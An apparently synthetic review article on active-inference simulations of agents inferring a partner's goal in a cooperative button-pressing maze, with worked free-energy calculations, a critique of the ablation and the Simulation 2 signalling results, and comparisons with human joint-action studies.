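# Simulation studies of active-inference agents that infer their partners' goals in cooperative tasks

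## Active inference and the problem of a partner's unknown goal

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience of how an agent, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, perceives and acts. The agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, and the theory derives both its beliefs and its actions from one rule, which is to keep a quantity called free energy low. Since 2015, researchers have put two such agents in one simulation, or paired one with a person, and studied whether each can infer the other's goal from its behaviour.

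Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive Inference*, simulate one of the simplest cases. Two agents walk through a small maze that contains a red button and a blue button. They succeed when both press the same one, and in the basic version either colour will do. Neither can ask the other which button it intends to press, but each sees the other's position and has to judge from its path whether it is heading for red or blue. Its own path gives the partner the same kind of evidence.

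### A partner's goal as a hidden state

Psychologists call a task like this a joint action. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, start from a common definition: two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in their surroundings, as when they move a sofa or play a duet. *Minimalist Social-Affective Value for Use in Joint Action* reviews several stricter definitions, including Michael Bratman's, which requires each party to intend the outcome, fit its plans to the other's, and be aware of the other's intentions. Michael Tomasello adds a joint commitment. The button task easily meets the looser definition. It probably does not meet the stricter ones, because the agents have a joint goal only because the programmers wrote one into their models, and nothing in the simulation corresponds to a commitment that an agent could keep or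 break.

To infer the goal behind a movement, an observer needs some prior expectation as well as the sight of the movement. Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010), in *Learning to understand others' actions*, give the example of a person in the street who raises a hand. The person may be hailing a taxi or fending off a wasp, and only the context makes one more likely than the other. *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* credits Jacob and Jeannerod with the general argument that if two intentions would produce the same action, no system using visual input alone can tell which intention lies behind it.

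In active inference, the partner's goal is therefore a hidden state, which the agent cannot observe and must infer. Friston and Frith (2015), in *A Duet for one*, use "hidden" in this sense for the causes of sensations, which an agent can reach only through their effects. Unlike most hidden states, such as the colour of a ball in a closed box, a partner's goal may change because of what the partner sees the agent do. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, model a person and a computer as two active-inference agents, each part of the other's environment, and the same holds for the two agents in the maze.

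### The discrete model

Simulations of the button-pressing kind divide time into steps and the world into a finite list of states. Each agent's generative model, its probabilistic account of how hidden states change and produce observations, has a few standard parts, which researchers label with letters:

- A, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. It covers, for instance, how probable a step to the left is if the partner's goal is red, and how probable if the goal is blue.
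- B, the transitions, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's own action.
- C, the preferences, is a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes that the agent wants. Goals and expectations thus have the same mathematical form.
- D, the initial beliefs, gives the probability of each hidden state before the agent has observed anything. An agent with no idea of its partner's goal splits this probability evenly.

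A policy is a sequence of actions that the agent may choose. Many versions add a term, E, for habits, which makes some policies more probable than others before the agent weighs their consequences.

After each observation the agent revises its beliefs. It takes what it believed a moment ago, works out with B what should hold now, and then shifts probability toward the states that make the new observation likely. In the simple form that Maisto and colleagues use, this is

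$$\mathbf{s}_t \approx \sigma\big(\ln \mathbf{A}\cdot\mathbf{o}_t + \ln(\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{s}_{t-1})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{s}_t$ is the list of probabilities for the hidden states at time $t$, $\mathbf{o}_t$ is the observation, and $\sigma$ (the softmax function) exponentiates each entry and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the formula is Bayes' rule: prior times likelihood, rescaled. Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, print a fuller version in which beliefs about later moments also correct beliefs about earlier ones.

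As an example of the update, suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of its partner's possible goals, red and blue. The partner steps left with probability 0.8 if its goal is red and 0.3 if its goal is blue. When the agent sees a step left, multiplying each prior probability by the probability of that step gives 0.40 for red and 0.15 for blue, so the probability of red rises to 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. A second step left raises it to 0.88.

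With two states an agent can apply Bayes' rule exactly. With many it usually cannot, or only at great cost, and even the small maze gives each agent 1,764 combinations of positions and goals to consider. Active inference therefore sets up the update as a search for the beliefs $Q(s)$ that minimise variational free energy:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}[\ln P(o\mid s)]$$

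The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Here it measures how far the agent has moved from its prior beliefs. The second part measures how well the new beliefs account for the observation. In the example, an agent that saw the step to the left and kept its beliefs at 0.5 would have a free energy of 0.71. Moving to 0.73 lowers it to 0.60, the lowest possible value, because free energy can never fall below the surprise of the observation, $-\ln 0.55$. The literature therefore describes free energy as an upper bound on surprise.

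### Scoring a policy

Choosing what to do requires a score for observations that have not happened yet. This score is the expected free energy of a policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{\tau}\Big( D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(o_\tau\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o_\tau)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s_\tau\mid\pi)}\big[\mathrm{H}[P(o_\tau\mid s_\tau)]\big]\Big)$$

The sum runs over future time steps $\tau$. $Q(o_\tau\mid\pi)$ is the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts if it follows the policy, and $P(o_\tau)$ is the distribution it prefers, taken from C. The divergence between them is the risk. The other term is the ambiguity, where $\mathrm{H}$ is entropy, a measure of spread. Ambiguity is large when the agent expects to reach states whose observations it could not predict even if it knew the state.

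Lower values of $G$ are better, but the sign of the formula varies in the literature. Donnarumma and colleagues print it as above. The 2022 preprint of *Interactive Inference* puts a minus sign on both terms, but its rule for choosing policies still favours low values of $G$. An agent that followed both literally would pursue the outcomes it least wants. The explanation next to the formula treats low risk as good, so Maisto and colleagues clearly meant agents to prefer low risk.

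For example, an agent with two policies might face a single future step that ends in either reward or no reward, with a preference of 0.9 for reward and 0.1 for no reward.

| Policy | Predicted outcomes | Divergence | Ambiguity | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Y | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

For X, the divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.1) = -0.094 + 0.139$, or about 0.04. For Y, it is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) = -0.294 + 0.805$, or about 0.51. X is far better on outcomes alone, but Y has the lower total.

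The reason is that the two policies would reveal different amounts about the hidden state. Suppose that state is the partner's goal, which is equally likely to be red or blue. Y might be to press red, which brings a reward only if the partner also wants red. The agent cannot predict the result, but the result will reveal the partner's goal, so Y has no ambiguity. X is an option that brings a reward four times in five whatever the partner wants. Its ambiguity of 0.50 is the entropy of a 0.8/0.2 split, and its result carries no information about the partner.

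Parr, Friston and Pezzulo (2023), in *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference*, describe another way to divide the same total, $G$. The pragmatic value is the average log-probability of the predicted outcomes under the agent's preferences, and the epistemic value is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. $G$ is minus the sum of the two. X has a pragmatic value of −0.54 and teaches the agent nothing, so its $G$ is 0.54. Y has a pragmatic value of −1.20 and an epistemic value of 0.69, the full uncertainty between two equally likely goals, so its $G$ is 0.51.

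Y wins narrowly, and the result depends on the agent's preferences. If the agent preferred reward to no reward by 0.95 to 0.05, X, the safe option, would win comfortably, with a score of 0.64 against 0.83 for Y. An active-inference agent's curiosity about its partner therefore depends on how the modeller sets C, and sharpening C weakens it.

Nor does the lower score settle the choice outright. The agent draws its policy at random, with probabilities

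$$\boldsymbol{\pi} = \sigma(\ln \mathbf{E} - \gamma\,\mathbf{G})$$

where $\gamma$ is a precision, the agent's confidence in its scores. With no habits and $\gamma = 1$, it would pick Y about 51% of the time. At $\gamma = 50$ it would do so about 85% of the time.

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives another version of the score, in which the preferences concern hidden states rather than outcomes. That paper and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) also include a novelty term, which rewards an agent for learning the parameters of its own model. This term drops out if the programmers have fixed the model in advance, because the agent then has no parameters to learn.

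### Continuous time

Song and arm movements do not fall naturally into steps, so the songbird and robot models use a continuous version of the theory. Its hidden states are quantities such as a joint's angle and velocity. The model predicts each sensory signal from these states, and the agent adjusts its beliefs to shrink the prediction error, which is the gap between signal and prediction. Each error is weighted by its precision, here the inverse of a variance, as the equations in *Active Vision in Binocular Depth Estimation* show. An agent that expects a hand at position 0 with precision 1, and sees it at position 10 with precision 4, settles on 8. The agent can also shrink the error by acting. It predicts the sensations of an arm that has moved, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction comes true. Friston and Frith point out that evidence that the arm is still at rest would tend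 to cancel this prediction, so the agent has to briefly turn down the precision of that evidence to move at all. According to Parr and colleagues, choosing between alternative futures is easier in the discrete version. Some models combine the two, with a discrete planner that sets targets for a continuous controller.

### Theory of mind, and what a simulation may show

Theory of mind is the ability to represent another agent's beliefs and goals as separate from one's own. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, explicitly give their focal agent this ability. The focal agent, the one whose reasoning the model describes, keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about what its partner believes, so it can represent a partner who is mistaken. The button-pressing agents have no theory of mind by that standard. Pitliya and colleagues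 object that the modellers assumed those agents share identical goals and tailored the task so that a partner's location already gives information about the goal.

Joint action may not need the separation. In *A predictive processing framework for joint action and communication*, Pezzulo, Knoblich and colleagues (2026) propose that people who act together rely on agent-neutral models, which predict the joint outcome regardless of who brings it about. The group includes all three researchers who developed the button model. How people act together is a question for experiments, and the group suggests some. In a simulation, the choice between shared and separate models matters most when the partners know different things, because a single shared model cannot represent a partner's false belief.

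In any study design, an agent that succeeds in a trial may have predicted its partner's next move, inferred the partner's goal, come to agree with the partner, or helped the partner. Evidence for one of these abilities is not evidence for the others.

An observer can predict a partner's actions without knowing its goal. If both buttons lie beyond the same corridor, for example, the observer can predict the partner's next few steps perfectly without knowing which button it wants. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, add that a good predictor may rely on a variable that only correlates with what the partner is considering. They also show that an agent can predict correctly and still respond badly. They had large language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same choice every time. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's move 96.8% of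 the time but scored 0.97 points a round below the best possible play. If it had acted on its own predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.05. That model is old, but *EnactToM* (2026) reports a similar gap in seven later ones. On its hard tasks, Gemini-Pro averaged 63.3% on questions about what others believed but 6.7% on tasks that required acting on those beliefs. Active-inference agents are less prone to this failure to act on predictions, because their predictions enter $G$ directly and $G$ drives the choice of policy.

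*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* argues that inferring another's goal matters most when the situation is new and past behaviour is no guide. It describes how Call and colleagues tried to isolate this ability in chimpanzees. An experimenter who had been handing over food stopped, either because he was unwilling (he teased the ape with it) or because he was unable (he clumsily dropped it). The researchers matched the movements in the two cases as closely as they could. A simulation meant to show goal inference needs a comparable control, in which the goal varies but the visible movement hardly does.

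Two agents can agree without inferring each other's goals. If both start with a strong preference for red, they will both press red without looking at each other. They can also disagree despite perfect inference, if one knows that its partner wants blue but still prefers red.

Helping requires that the partner's outcome count in the agent's own score. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, make this a separate number, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1:

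$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

Their agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. With these payoffs, cooperating in a single round gives an agent a better social score only if $\lambda$ exceeds $(1+p)/5$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to its partner cooperating. At $\lambda = 0$ it defects, however accurate its $p$. The simulations showed the same pattern over many rounds, as agents that learned to model their opponent but gave its payoff no weight did not cooperate materially more than agents without such learning. When only one agent had a high $\lambda$, its partner could exploit it. The experimenters set $\lambda$ by hand, and $G_{\text{self}}$ and $G_{\text{other}}$ are expected payoffs with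 the sign reversed, so the result is more about valuing another's payoff in general than about active inference.

Experiments on animals and children are designed to separate concern for a partner from self-interest. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, 36 chimpanzees and 36 infants could hand an object to an adult who could not reach it. The researchers varied whether the adult was reaching for the object and whether the adult offered a reward, so a subject responding to the adult's goal would behave differently from one interested in the reward. The button task has no such contrast. Each agent gets what it prefers only if its partner also succeeds, so an agent that cared about its partner would have reason to take the same path as one that cared only about itself.

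## Inferring a shared goal from a partner's movements

Maisto and colleagues call their account of the button-pressing task interactive inference. The preprint dates from 2022 and the journal version, which changes several details, from 2024. Each agent has to infer a hidden state, which is the colour that the pair will press. In Simulation 1 neither agent knows a colour in advance, so the pair has to settle on one.

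### The maze and the agents' models

The maze has 21 places. The routes that Maisto and colleagues list imply a five-by-five grid with four squares missing:

| 1 | 2 | 3 (grey starts) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | wall | 7 | wall | 8 |
| 9 | 10 (red) | 11 | 12 (blue) | 13 |
| 14 | wall | 15 | wall | 16 |
| 17 | 18 | 19 (white starts) | 20 | 21 |

At each step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or waits. The shortest route from either start to either button runs through the centre and takes three moves. For the grey agent to press the blue button, this route is 3, 7, 11, 12. The outer route (3, 4, 5, 8, 13, 12) takes five moves.

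Each agent tracks its own place, its partner's place and the joint goal, which has four possible values: both press blue, both press red, or one presses each colour, in either arrangement. This gives 1,764 hidden states (21 × 21 × 4). Adding a third agent in the same way would raise the number to 74,088, and Maisto and colleagues suggest that in larger groups an agent might track an average member instead.

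At the start of Simulation 1, each agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to both-blue, 0.5 to both-red and zero to the two mixed goals. No observation in that trial can raise a prior of zero, so the agent is choosing between two hypotheses.

A policy in this model is a plan for both agents, although each agent can carry out only its own half. Each agent has five possible moves, so there are 25 joint moves at every step and nearly ten million joint sequences of five steps. The agents consider only 25 of these sequences (24 in one place in the preprint). The modellers wrote the list, which covers central and outer routes, with and without waiting.

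### One perception-action cycle

At the start of each cycle, each agent observes its own position and receives its partner's position and last action directly from the partner. It also observes a cue about the joint goal. The simulation draws this cue at random, with probabilities that depend on both agents' positions. The agent uses these observations to update its probabilities for the joint goals, a step that Maisto and colleagues call task goal inference.

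The agent then performs plan inference, scoring the 25 joint plans by their expected free energy. Before the first move of the first trial, the plan that sends both agents straight to the blue button ties for the best score with the plan that sends both straight to the red one. The plans that send them straight to opposite buttons score worst. The agent draws a plan at random, favouring those with better scores, makes its own next move, and starts a new cycle. At the end of the trial, both agents observe a win if they stand on the same button and a loss if they do not.

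Because of the tie, a pair can fail even though both agents plan sensibly. The grey agent may draw the plan in which both press red while the white agent draws the plan in which both press blue. Each agent's plan then includes a move that its partner will not make.

### How a position becomes evidence

The odds of the goal cue depend on a score that Maisto and colleagues call salience. For a place $x$ and the blue button it is

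$$v_{\text{blue}}(x) = \frac{d(x,\text{red})}{d(x,\text{red})+d(x,\text{blue})}\,\big(1-(m-0.5)\big)$$

where $d$ is straight-line distance and $m$ is the largest probability in the agent's prior over joint goals. The nearer an agent is to blue, relative to red, the higher the score for blue. To score a joint goal, the model multiplies the two agents' scores for the colours which that goal assigns them.

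For example, suppose the prior is 0.5 for each colour, so that the second factor equals 1. White stands at place 13, three squares from red and one from blue. Grey is somewhere in the central column, equally far from both. White's scores are 3/4 for blue and 1/4 for red, and grey's are 1/2 for each. Multiplying the two agents' scores gives 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 for both-blue and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for both-red. Dividing each product by their sum gives a posterior of 0.75 for blue. The example leaves out some randomness, because the simulated agents update on a randomly drawn cue and not on the scores themselves.

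The same arithmetic shows how much each route reveals about an agent's goal. In the table below, the grey agent walks the outer route to blue while the white agent stays in the central column and treats each new position as fresh evidence.

| Grey's place | Score for blue | Probability of both-blue so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
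| 13 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the central route the score is 0.50 at places 3, 7 and 11, and jumps to 1.00 at the button. An agent that goes straight to blue therefore gives its partner no evidence that it is heading there until it arrives. This matters for interpreting the results because the agents score the straight routes highest in the first trial.

The second factor in the formula lowers the salience of every place when the agent already has a strong prior. The factor is 0.8 when $m$ is 0.7 and 0.5 when $m$ is 1. Maisto and colleagues describe it as a simple form of attention, in which an uncertain agent relies more on what it sees. The factor would cancel in a plain Bayesian update like the one above, because it shrinks both colours' scores equally. It could still matter elsewhere in the model, where salience sets how reliably an agent sees its partner's location. They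 state that this reliability runs from 0.75 to 1, but the logistic formula and parameters they print give values from about 0.09 to 0.85. Anyone rebuilding the model from the article would have to guess what the code does here.

The product also includes the agent's own position as evidence about the joint goal. Suppose white is at 13, next to blue, and grey is at 9, next to red. Both-blue scores 0.75 × 0.25 and both-red scores 0.25 × 0.75, so each agent still gives each of these goals a probability of 0.5. The mixed goal, with white going to blue and grey to red, scores 0.75 × 0.75, three times as much as either, and describes what the pair is about to do. But the agents gave it a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability.

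Maisto and colleagues present the inference as applying the principle of rational action, the expectation that a partner will take an efficient path to its goal. The distance score only approximates this principle because it ignores walls, effort and direction of travel. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, implemented the principle directly. Their observer has a model of how an agent plans a route through a maze, in which each move carries a penalty and the agent usually, but not always, chooses the route with the lowest total penalty. The observer infers the goal by applying Bayes' rule to this model.

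The two methods disagree even in the button maze. When grey steps from 3 to 4, the shortest remaining route to each button grows from three moves to four. An observer who counts moves therefore can't tell which button grey wants, but the distance score for blue has already risen to 0.59.

Experiments with people suggest when simple rules are adequate for inferring a goal from movement. In *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains*, Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021) showed 80 people recordings of an actor reaching for one of 18 objects on a table, stopped each recording partway, and asked which object the actor wanted. They compared a model that plans the movement of the actor's body with three simpler rules, one of which uses only the distance from wrist to object. The planning model predicted people's guesses slightly better early in the reach and in some scenes with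 an obstacle. The simple rules did increasingly well as the hand approached its target. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 participants saw an agent's action on a set of blocks and chose which of two final arrangements it was trying to build. A planning-based model matched human judgements closely (a correlation of 0.88 across goal and action inferences) and clearly better than heuristic models did.

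Maisto and colleagues say they could have used a more complex measure but found distance sufficient in this setting. That seems right for a symmetrical maze with one button on each side, but distance would mislead an agent in a maze where a wall forces its partner to walk away from the goal before approaching it.

### Simulation 1

Maisto and colleagues first show a single run of 100 trials. An agent's prior for each trial is based on its posterior belief at the end of the previous one. An agent often finishes a trial certain of a colour, and if it began the next one equally certain, it would hardly ever change its belief. The modellers therefore multiply the belief by a fixed factor that keeps the prior for either colour at or below 0.7. They interpret this as the agents' assumption that the goal might change between trials.

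The researchers also occasionally reverse the white agent's belief. If it favoured red, they set the probability of blue to 0.7 (1 in the preprint). The pair usually fails just after such a change, because each agent now has a fairly strong prior for a different colour and pursues it. The pair recovers within one or a few trials. Apart from these failures and some in the opening trials, the agents nearly always press the same button.

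Maisto and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times and examined the first 15 trials. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two agents' beliefs about the joint goal. The divergence starts near zero because both agents are equally undecided, rises for a few trials as they come to favour different colours, and falls once they agree. Two agents that lean 0.7 to 0.3 in opposite directions, for example, have a divergence of 0.34. The average curve omits outlying runs, so it probably understates how much the most discordant pairs disagreed. Over the same trials, the success rate climbs from 50%, which is chance, to above 90%.

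The temporary disagreement is slightly odd, because the two agents have the same prior, see the same positions and use a score that doesn't depend on which agent computes it. If they applied the distance rule exactly, their beliefs would always be identical. The disagreement presumably comes from chance, for instance because each agent draws its own goal cue.

A much simpler pair of agents that never look at each other would also improve from 50% to above 90%. Suppose each agent picks a colour at random, repeats it after a win, and picks at random again after a loss. Half of such pairs succeed on the first trial and keep succeeding, half of the rest succeed on the second, and so on, which gives success rates of 50%, 75%, 88% and 94% over the first four trials. If one agent then changed colour, the pair would fail twice on average before matching again. The success curve alone is therefore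 weak evidence of goal inference, and the case for it depends mostly on the control simulation.

### The ablation

Maisto and colleagues recognise that their agents might align either by watching each other's movements during a trial or by learning from wins and losses afterwards. To separate these, the researchers ran an ablation. They made the table that links positions to joint goals uniform, so that no position favoured any colour, but kept the win-or-lose feedback.

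Performance dropped sharply. The agents kept switching between red and blue, and their beliefs did not converge over the trials. Maisto and colleagues conclude that interactive inference is the key to alignment, but they acknowledge that weighting feedback more heavily might have helped.

The result shows that these agents need evidence from position in order to align, but not that they infer each other's intentions while walking. The uniform table removes the information in every position, including the final one, where an agent can see which button its partner has pressed. If both agents take the central route, only that final position is informative. The ablated agents may have mainly lost the ability to remember which colour had worked.

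The ablated agents may not have been able to learn the winning colour from feedback. Maisto and colleagues define a win in Simulation 1 only by whether the two agents occupy the same button. An agent that knows both positions already knows whether it has won, so feedback about the win gives it no further information about colour. If the code follows that definition, the ablated agents could not learn that blue had succeeded last time. They then had less information than the simple pair that repeats a winning colour, and their failure was almost inevitable.

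The first trial is a cleaner test of whether watching a partner helps, because neither agent has any history and only what it sees within the trial can lift the pair above chance. The average success rate there is about 50%, close to chance. Maisto and colleagues report that in early trials one agent sometimes just follows the other and succeeds, which is possible when one of them waits or takes a longer path. With 100 runs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so there could be a small benefit from watching but not a large one. Resetting both priors to 0.5 after every trial would make all 15 trials usable for this test and give a much more precise estimate.

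### What the modellers built in

The two agents in Simulation 1 have identical models except for their starting positions. Because this is self-play, each agent's assumptions about its partner are correct by design. The partner has the same 25 plans, dislikes the same outcomes and interprets distance in the same way. The simulation therefore does not test how an agent would manage with a partner that preferred longer routes and took the outer path to both colours.

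The direct exchange of actions is a milder shortcut. Maisto and colleagues adopted it for simplicity and note that in a slightly more complex model, the agents could have observed each other's actions instead. The shortcut makes little difference in a maze of 21 squares, because an agent that sees its partner on square 4 and then on square 5 can work out that it moved right. With a human arm or a walking robot, however, identifying the movement is a hard problem in itself.

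Pitliya and colleagues object to the assumption that the agents have identical goals, which comes partly from the model's settings. The mixed hypotheses could in principle represent complementary goals, with the white agent required to press red and the grey agent to press blue. But the modellers would have to change the priors and the definition of a win by hand. The agents could not discover that the task had changed, because they rule out the mixed goals before they start.

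The model has one variable for what the pair will do and no separate variables for what white and grey each want, so the agents do not quite infer a partner's goal. When grey's probability for both-blue rises to 0.75, that number represents both grey's guess about white and grey's own inclination. Pezzulo and colleagues, who favour agent-neutral models, would see this as a strength, but it makes the simulation hard to use as evidence that one agent has understood another.

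Alignment alone would not be evidence that agents have beliefs about a shared goal. In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) simulated 100 active-inference "birds", each of which infers its own heading from the headings of its neighbours. The birds gradually line up, although no bird's model contains a shared goal or plan. The paper contrasts them with models of human joint action, such as the maze, which represent shared goals and plans explicitly.

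The agents in Simulation 1 also usually start with no preference between red and blue, so neither has an existing preference for the other to detect. If they end up on blue, they have chosen it jointly. The success rate therefore measures how often the agents agree, not how accurately they infer each other's goals.

The imposed changes of mind are the exception, because after one of them the white agent does favour a particular colour, and the grey agent's belief about that preference can be true or false. But grey may favour the old colour just as strongly, and nothing in the two models gives white's new preference more weight. The pair may therefore recover because grey adopts the new colour or because white returns to the old one, and only the first would suggest that grey had inferred what white wanted. Maisto and colleagues describe the pair as realigning on the new goal, but they show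 this in one example run and do not count how often each agent switches to the other's colour. In their other simulation, one agent knows the required colour from the outset, so its partner has a definite fact to infer.

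## Moving so that a partner can read the goal

Neither agent in Simulation 1 knows the colour in advance, so neither can tell the other. When only one partner knows the goal, it can choose a movement that makes the goal easier to see. This is called signalling, and it often takes extra time or effort. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, give the example of a volleyball player who exaggerates a movement so that teammates can tell whether the pass will go left or right. The exaggerated movement both passes the ball and informs teammates, whereas pointing or shouting would only inform them.

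### How people signal

*The body talks*, by Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues, reviews experiments in which a leader knows the goal and a follower does not. Sacheli and colleagues had pairs grasp a bottle together, at either an upper or a lower point, and told only the leader which. Leaders aiming for the upper point raised their arm much sooner than they did when the follower had also been told. In Vesper and Richardson's four-button experiment, the way leaders changed their reach depended on the button, which a general habit of exaggerating movements would not produce.

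People also signal less when it no longer helps. In a session of 552 trials, Candidi and colleagues gave leaders sequences of three grasps that followed a rule, such as up, down, up. Pezzulo and Vesper (2016) explain in *Using sensorimotor communication to enhance on-line social interactions* that a follower who had picked up the rule could predict the third grasp but not the first two. Leaders usually stopped signalling once the follower had implicitly learned the rule. In *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions*, people signalled less as signals became more costly and as the receiver became less uncertain, as a game-theoretic model predicted.

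Liu (2022), in *Hierarchical Integration of Communicative and Spatial Perspective Taking Demands*, found that people pointed along longer paths when they meant to communicate and when the other person's viewpoint was harder to take. The two demands together lengthened the path by less than the sum of their separate effects. Liu concludes that people are about as informative as they need to be.

A movement can inform a partner without being a deliberate signal. A running gazelle leaves tracks that a lion may read, but it does not run in order to leave them. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest using flexibility to tell the two kinds of movement apart. A deliberate signal should appear when a partner is present and uncertain, and disappear when the same person acts alone. They add that few experiments have controlled for this difference.

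### The human study behind the maze

Maisto and colleagues write that their maze closely mimics the setting of an earlier human study, Pezzulo and Dindo's *What should I do next?* (2011), and they use the match with its data as support for their model. The study's abstract describes a different task, the Tower Game, in which a person and a computer build a tower of coloured blocks together and only the person knows the pattern, for instance red, blue, red, blue. The later review and slides also describe a tower-building task, and none of the three accounts mentions a maze.

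In both tasks, one side knows the joint goal and can spend effort on revealing it. But the partner in the Tower Game was a computer, so the study is not one of the human–human experiments whose dynamics Maisto and colleagues say they reproduce.

In Pezzulo and Dindo's study, a computer ran a probabilistic model of joint action, so it could use a person's moves as cues to the pattern and choose complementary moves. They report that people took their partner's uncertainty into account when they signalled. According to the review, people stopped signalling once the partner had resolved that uncertainty.

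The comparison with the maze uses one graph from each study. In the human data, people were likely to choose the uninformative option only when they judged the follower's uncertainty to be very low, and the simulated leader behaves similarly. Maisto and colleagues call the agreement good but give no measure of fit. Any theory in which signalling declines as the follower learns would predict a curve of roughly this shape, so the match is little evidence for active inference over rival theories.

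### A theory with an explicit reward for being understood

One such rival, the 2013 theory, assumes that both partners have the same internal models, one for each possible action, and that each model gives a probability distribution over movements. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer which action the actor is performing. The actor starts from the usual distribution for its action and tends to discard movements that a competing action would also be likely to produce. The result is the signalling distribution.

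As a simplified example, suppose that early in a reach the hand is on average 1 cm to the right of the midline for a right-hand target and 1 cm to the left for a left-hand target, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. An observer with no prior expectation who sees the hand 1 cm to the right gives the right-hand target a probability of 0.62. If the hand swings out to 3 cm, the probability rises to 0.82. The penalty for shifting the whole distribution by those 2 cm is 0.5, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the usual movement.

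The actor decides how far to deviate by weighing this drawback against the benefit, which it estimates by simulating the observer's inference. Deviating has no benefit if the observer would recognise the action anyway. Pezzulo and colleagues tried the method on two artificial reaching movements that largely overlap. With signalling, the movements separated soon after the start and returned close to their usual paths by the end. The deviation also depends on the alternatives, so an upward reach takes a different form when the other option is down than when it is the centre.

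The theory produces signalling because its designers included a term for the observer's recognition. Maisto and colleagues call such formulations ad hoc and claim that signalling emerges in their own model without a recognition term.

### Simulation 2

In Simulation 2, the white agent is the leader and knows which button the pair must press, for example red. The grey agent is the follower and has the same model as in Simulation 1. In the leader's model, a trial is won only if both agents reach red. The leader's initial belief also differs, with a probability of 0.5 for the goal in which both agents press red and 0.5 for the mixed goal in which white presses red and grey presses blue.

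The leader's short route to red goes through places 15, 11 and 10. As with every central route, a watching partner learns nothing about the goal until the last step. The long route, through 18, 17, 14, 9 and 10, takes two more moves but leads toward the red side from the start. A partner watching the leader take it would assign the right colour a probability of 0.94 before the last move, as with grey's outer route to blue.

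A follower that hurries cannot use all of this evidence. On its short route, it has to turn toward a button on its third move. By then it has seen only two of the leader's moves, and its probability is 0.70.

Maisto and colleagues first show one run of 30 trials. The leader tends to take the long route in the early trials, while the follower takes the short one in almost all of them. The pair fails in the first two trials and succeeds in the other 28. In 100 repetitions, the leader strongly favours the long route for about five trials. Its preference then weakens, and the short route becomes the more likely choice at about trial 10, where the graph of the two routes' scores ends. Meanwhile, the agents' beliefs converge and their success rate rises.

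When the researchers removed the epistemic term from the expected free energy, the leader took the long route significantly less often. Behaviour also aligned more slowly, and success rose more slowly. The epistemic term therefore contributes to the signalling, which appears to help.

It is hard to judge from the success rate how much moving this way helps, because the correct colour never changes during a run. As in Simulation 1, a follower could do well while ignoring its partner. If the leader always pressed red, a follower that switched colour only after a loss would succeed from the second trial at the latest, slightly better than the pair in the 30-trial example. If the researchers drew a new colour for every trial, remembering earlier trials wouldn't help, and the success rate would directly measure how well the follower read the leader's movements.

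### Where the signalling comes from

Maisto and colleagues give two reasons why the leader signals. First, expected free energy favors plans that reduce uncertainty as well as plans that lead to a win. Second, the leader's belief is about the joint goal, so it includes the follower's uncertainty as if it were the leader's own. The leader is certain that it should press red but unsure which button grey will press. Maisto and colleagues therefore treat the entropy of this belief as the leader's estimate of the follower's uncertainty.

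At least at first, that estimate comes from the modellers rather than from watching the follower. They split the leader's initial belief by hand to reflect what the follower does not know. If they had given the leader a probability of 1 for both-red, it would have started with no uncertainty to reduce.

The entropy of the leader's belief is also an imperfect substitute for what the follower knows. Suppose the follower wrongly became convinced that the goal was blue and kept going there. The leader would grow confident that the follower was going to press blue, and the entropy of its belief would fall. On Maisto and colleagues' account, the leader should then signal less, although this follower needs the signal more than an undecided one. The 2013 theory could handle the case if the leader's simulation of the follower included the follower's mistaken prior.

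The explanation has a more basic problem. According to the printed formulas, the leader, white, learns nothing from its own route about which button grey will press. The evidence for a joint goal is white's score for its colour multiplied by grey's score for its colour. The leader considers only two joint goals, and white presses red in both, so white's score cancels. For example, if white is at place 9 and grey is in the central column, the both-red goal and the mixed goal each score 0.75 × 0.5. The detour may in fact change grey's beliefs, but the leader's model does not connect them to white's movements.

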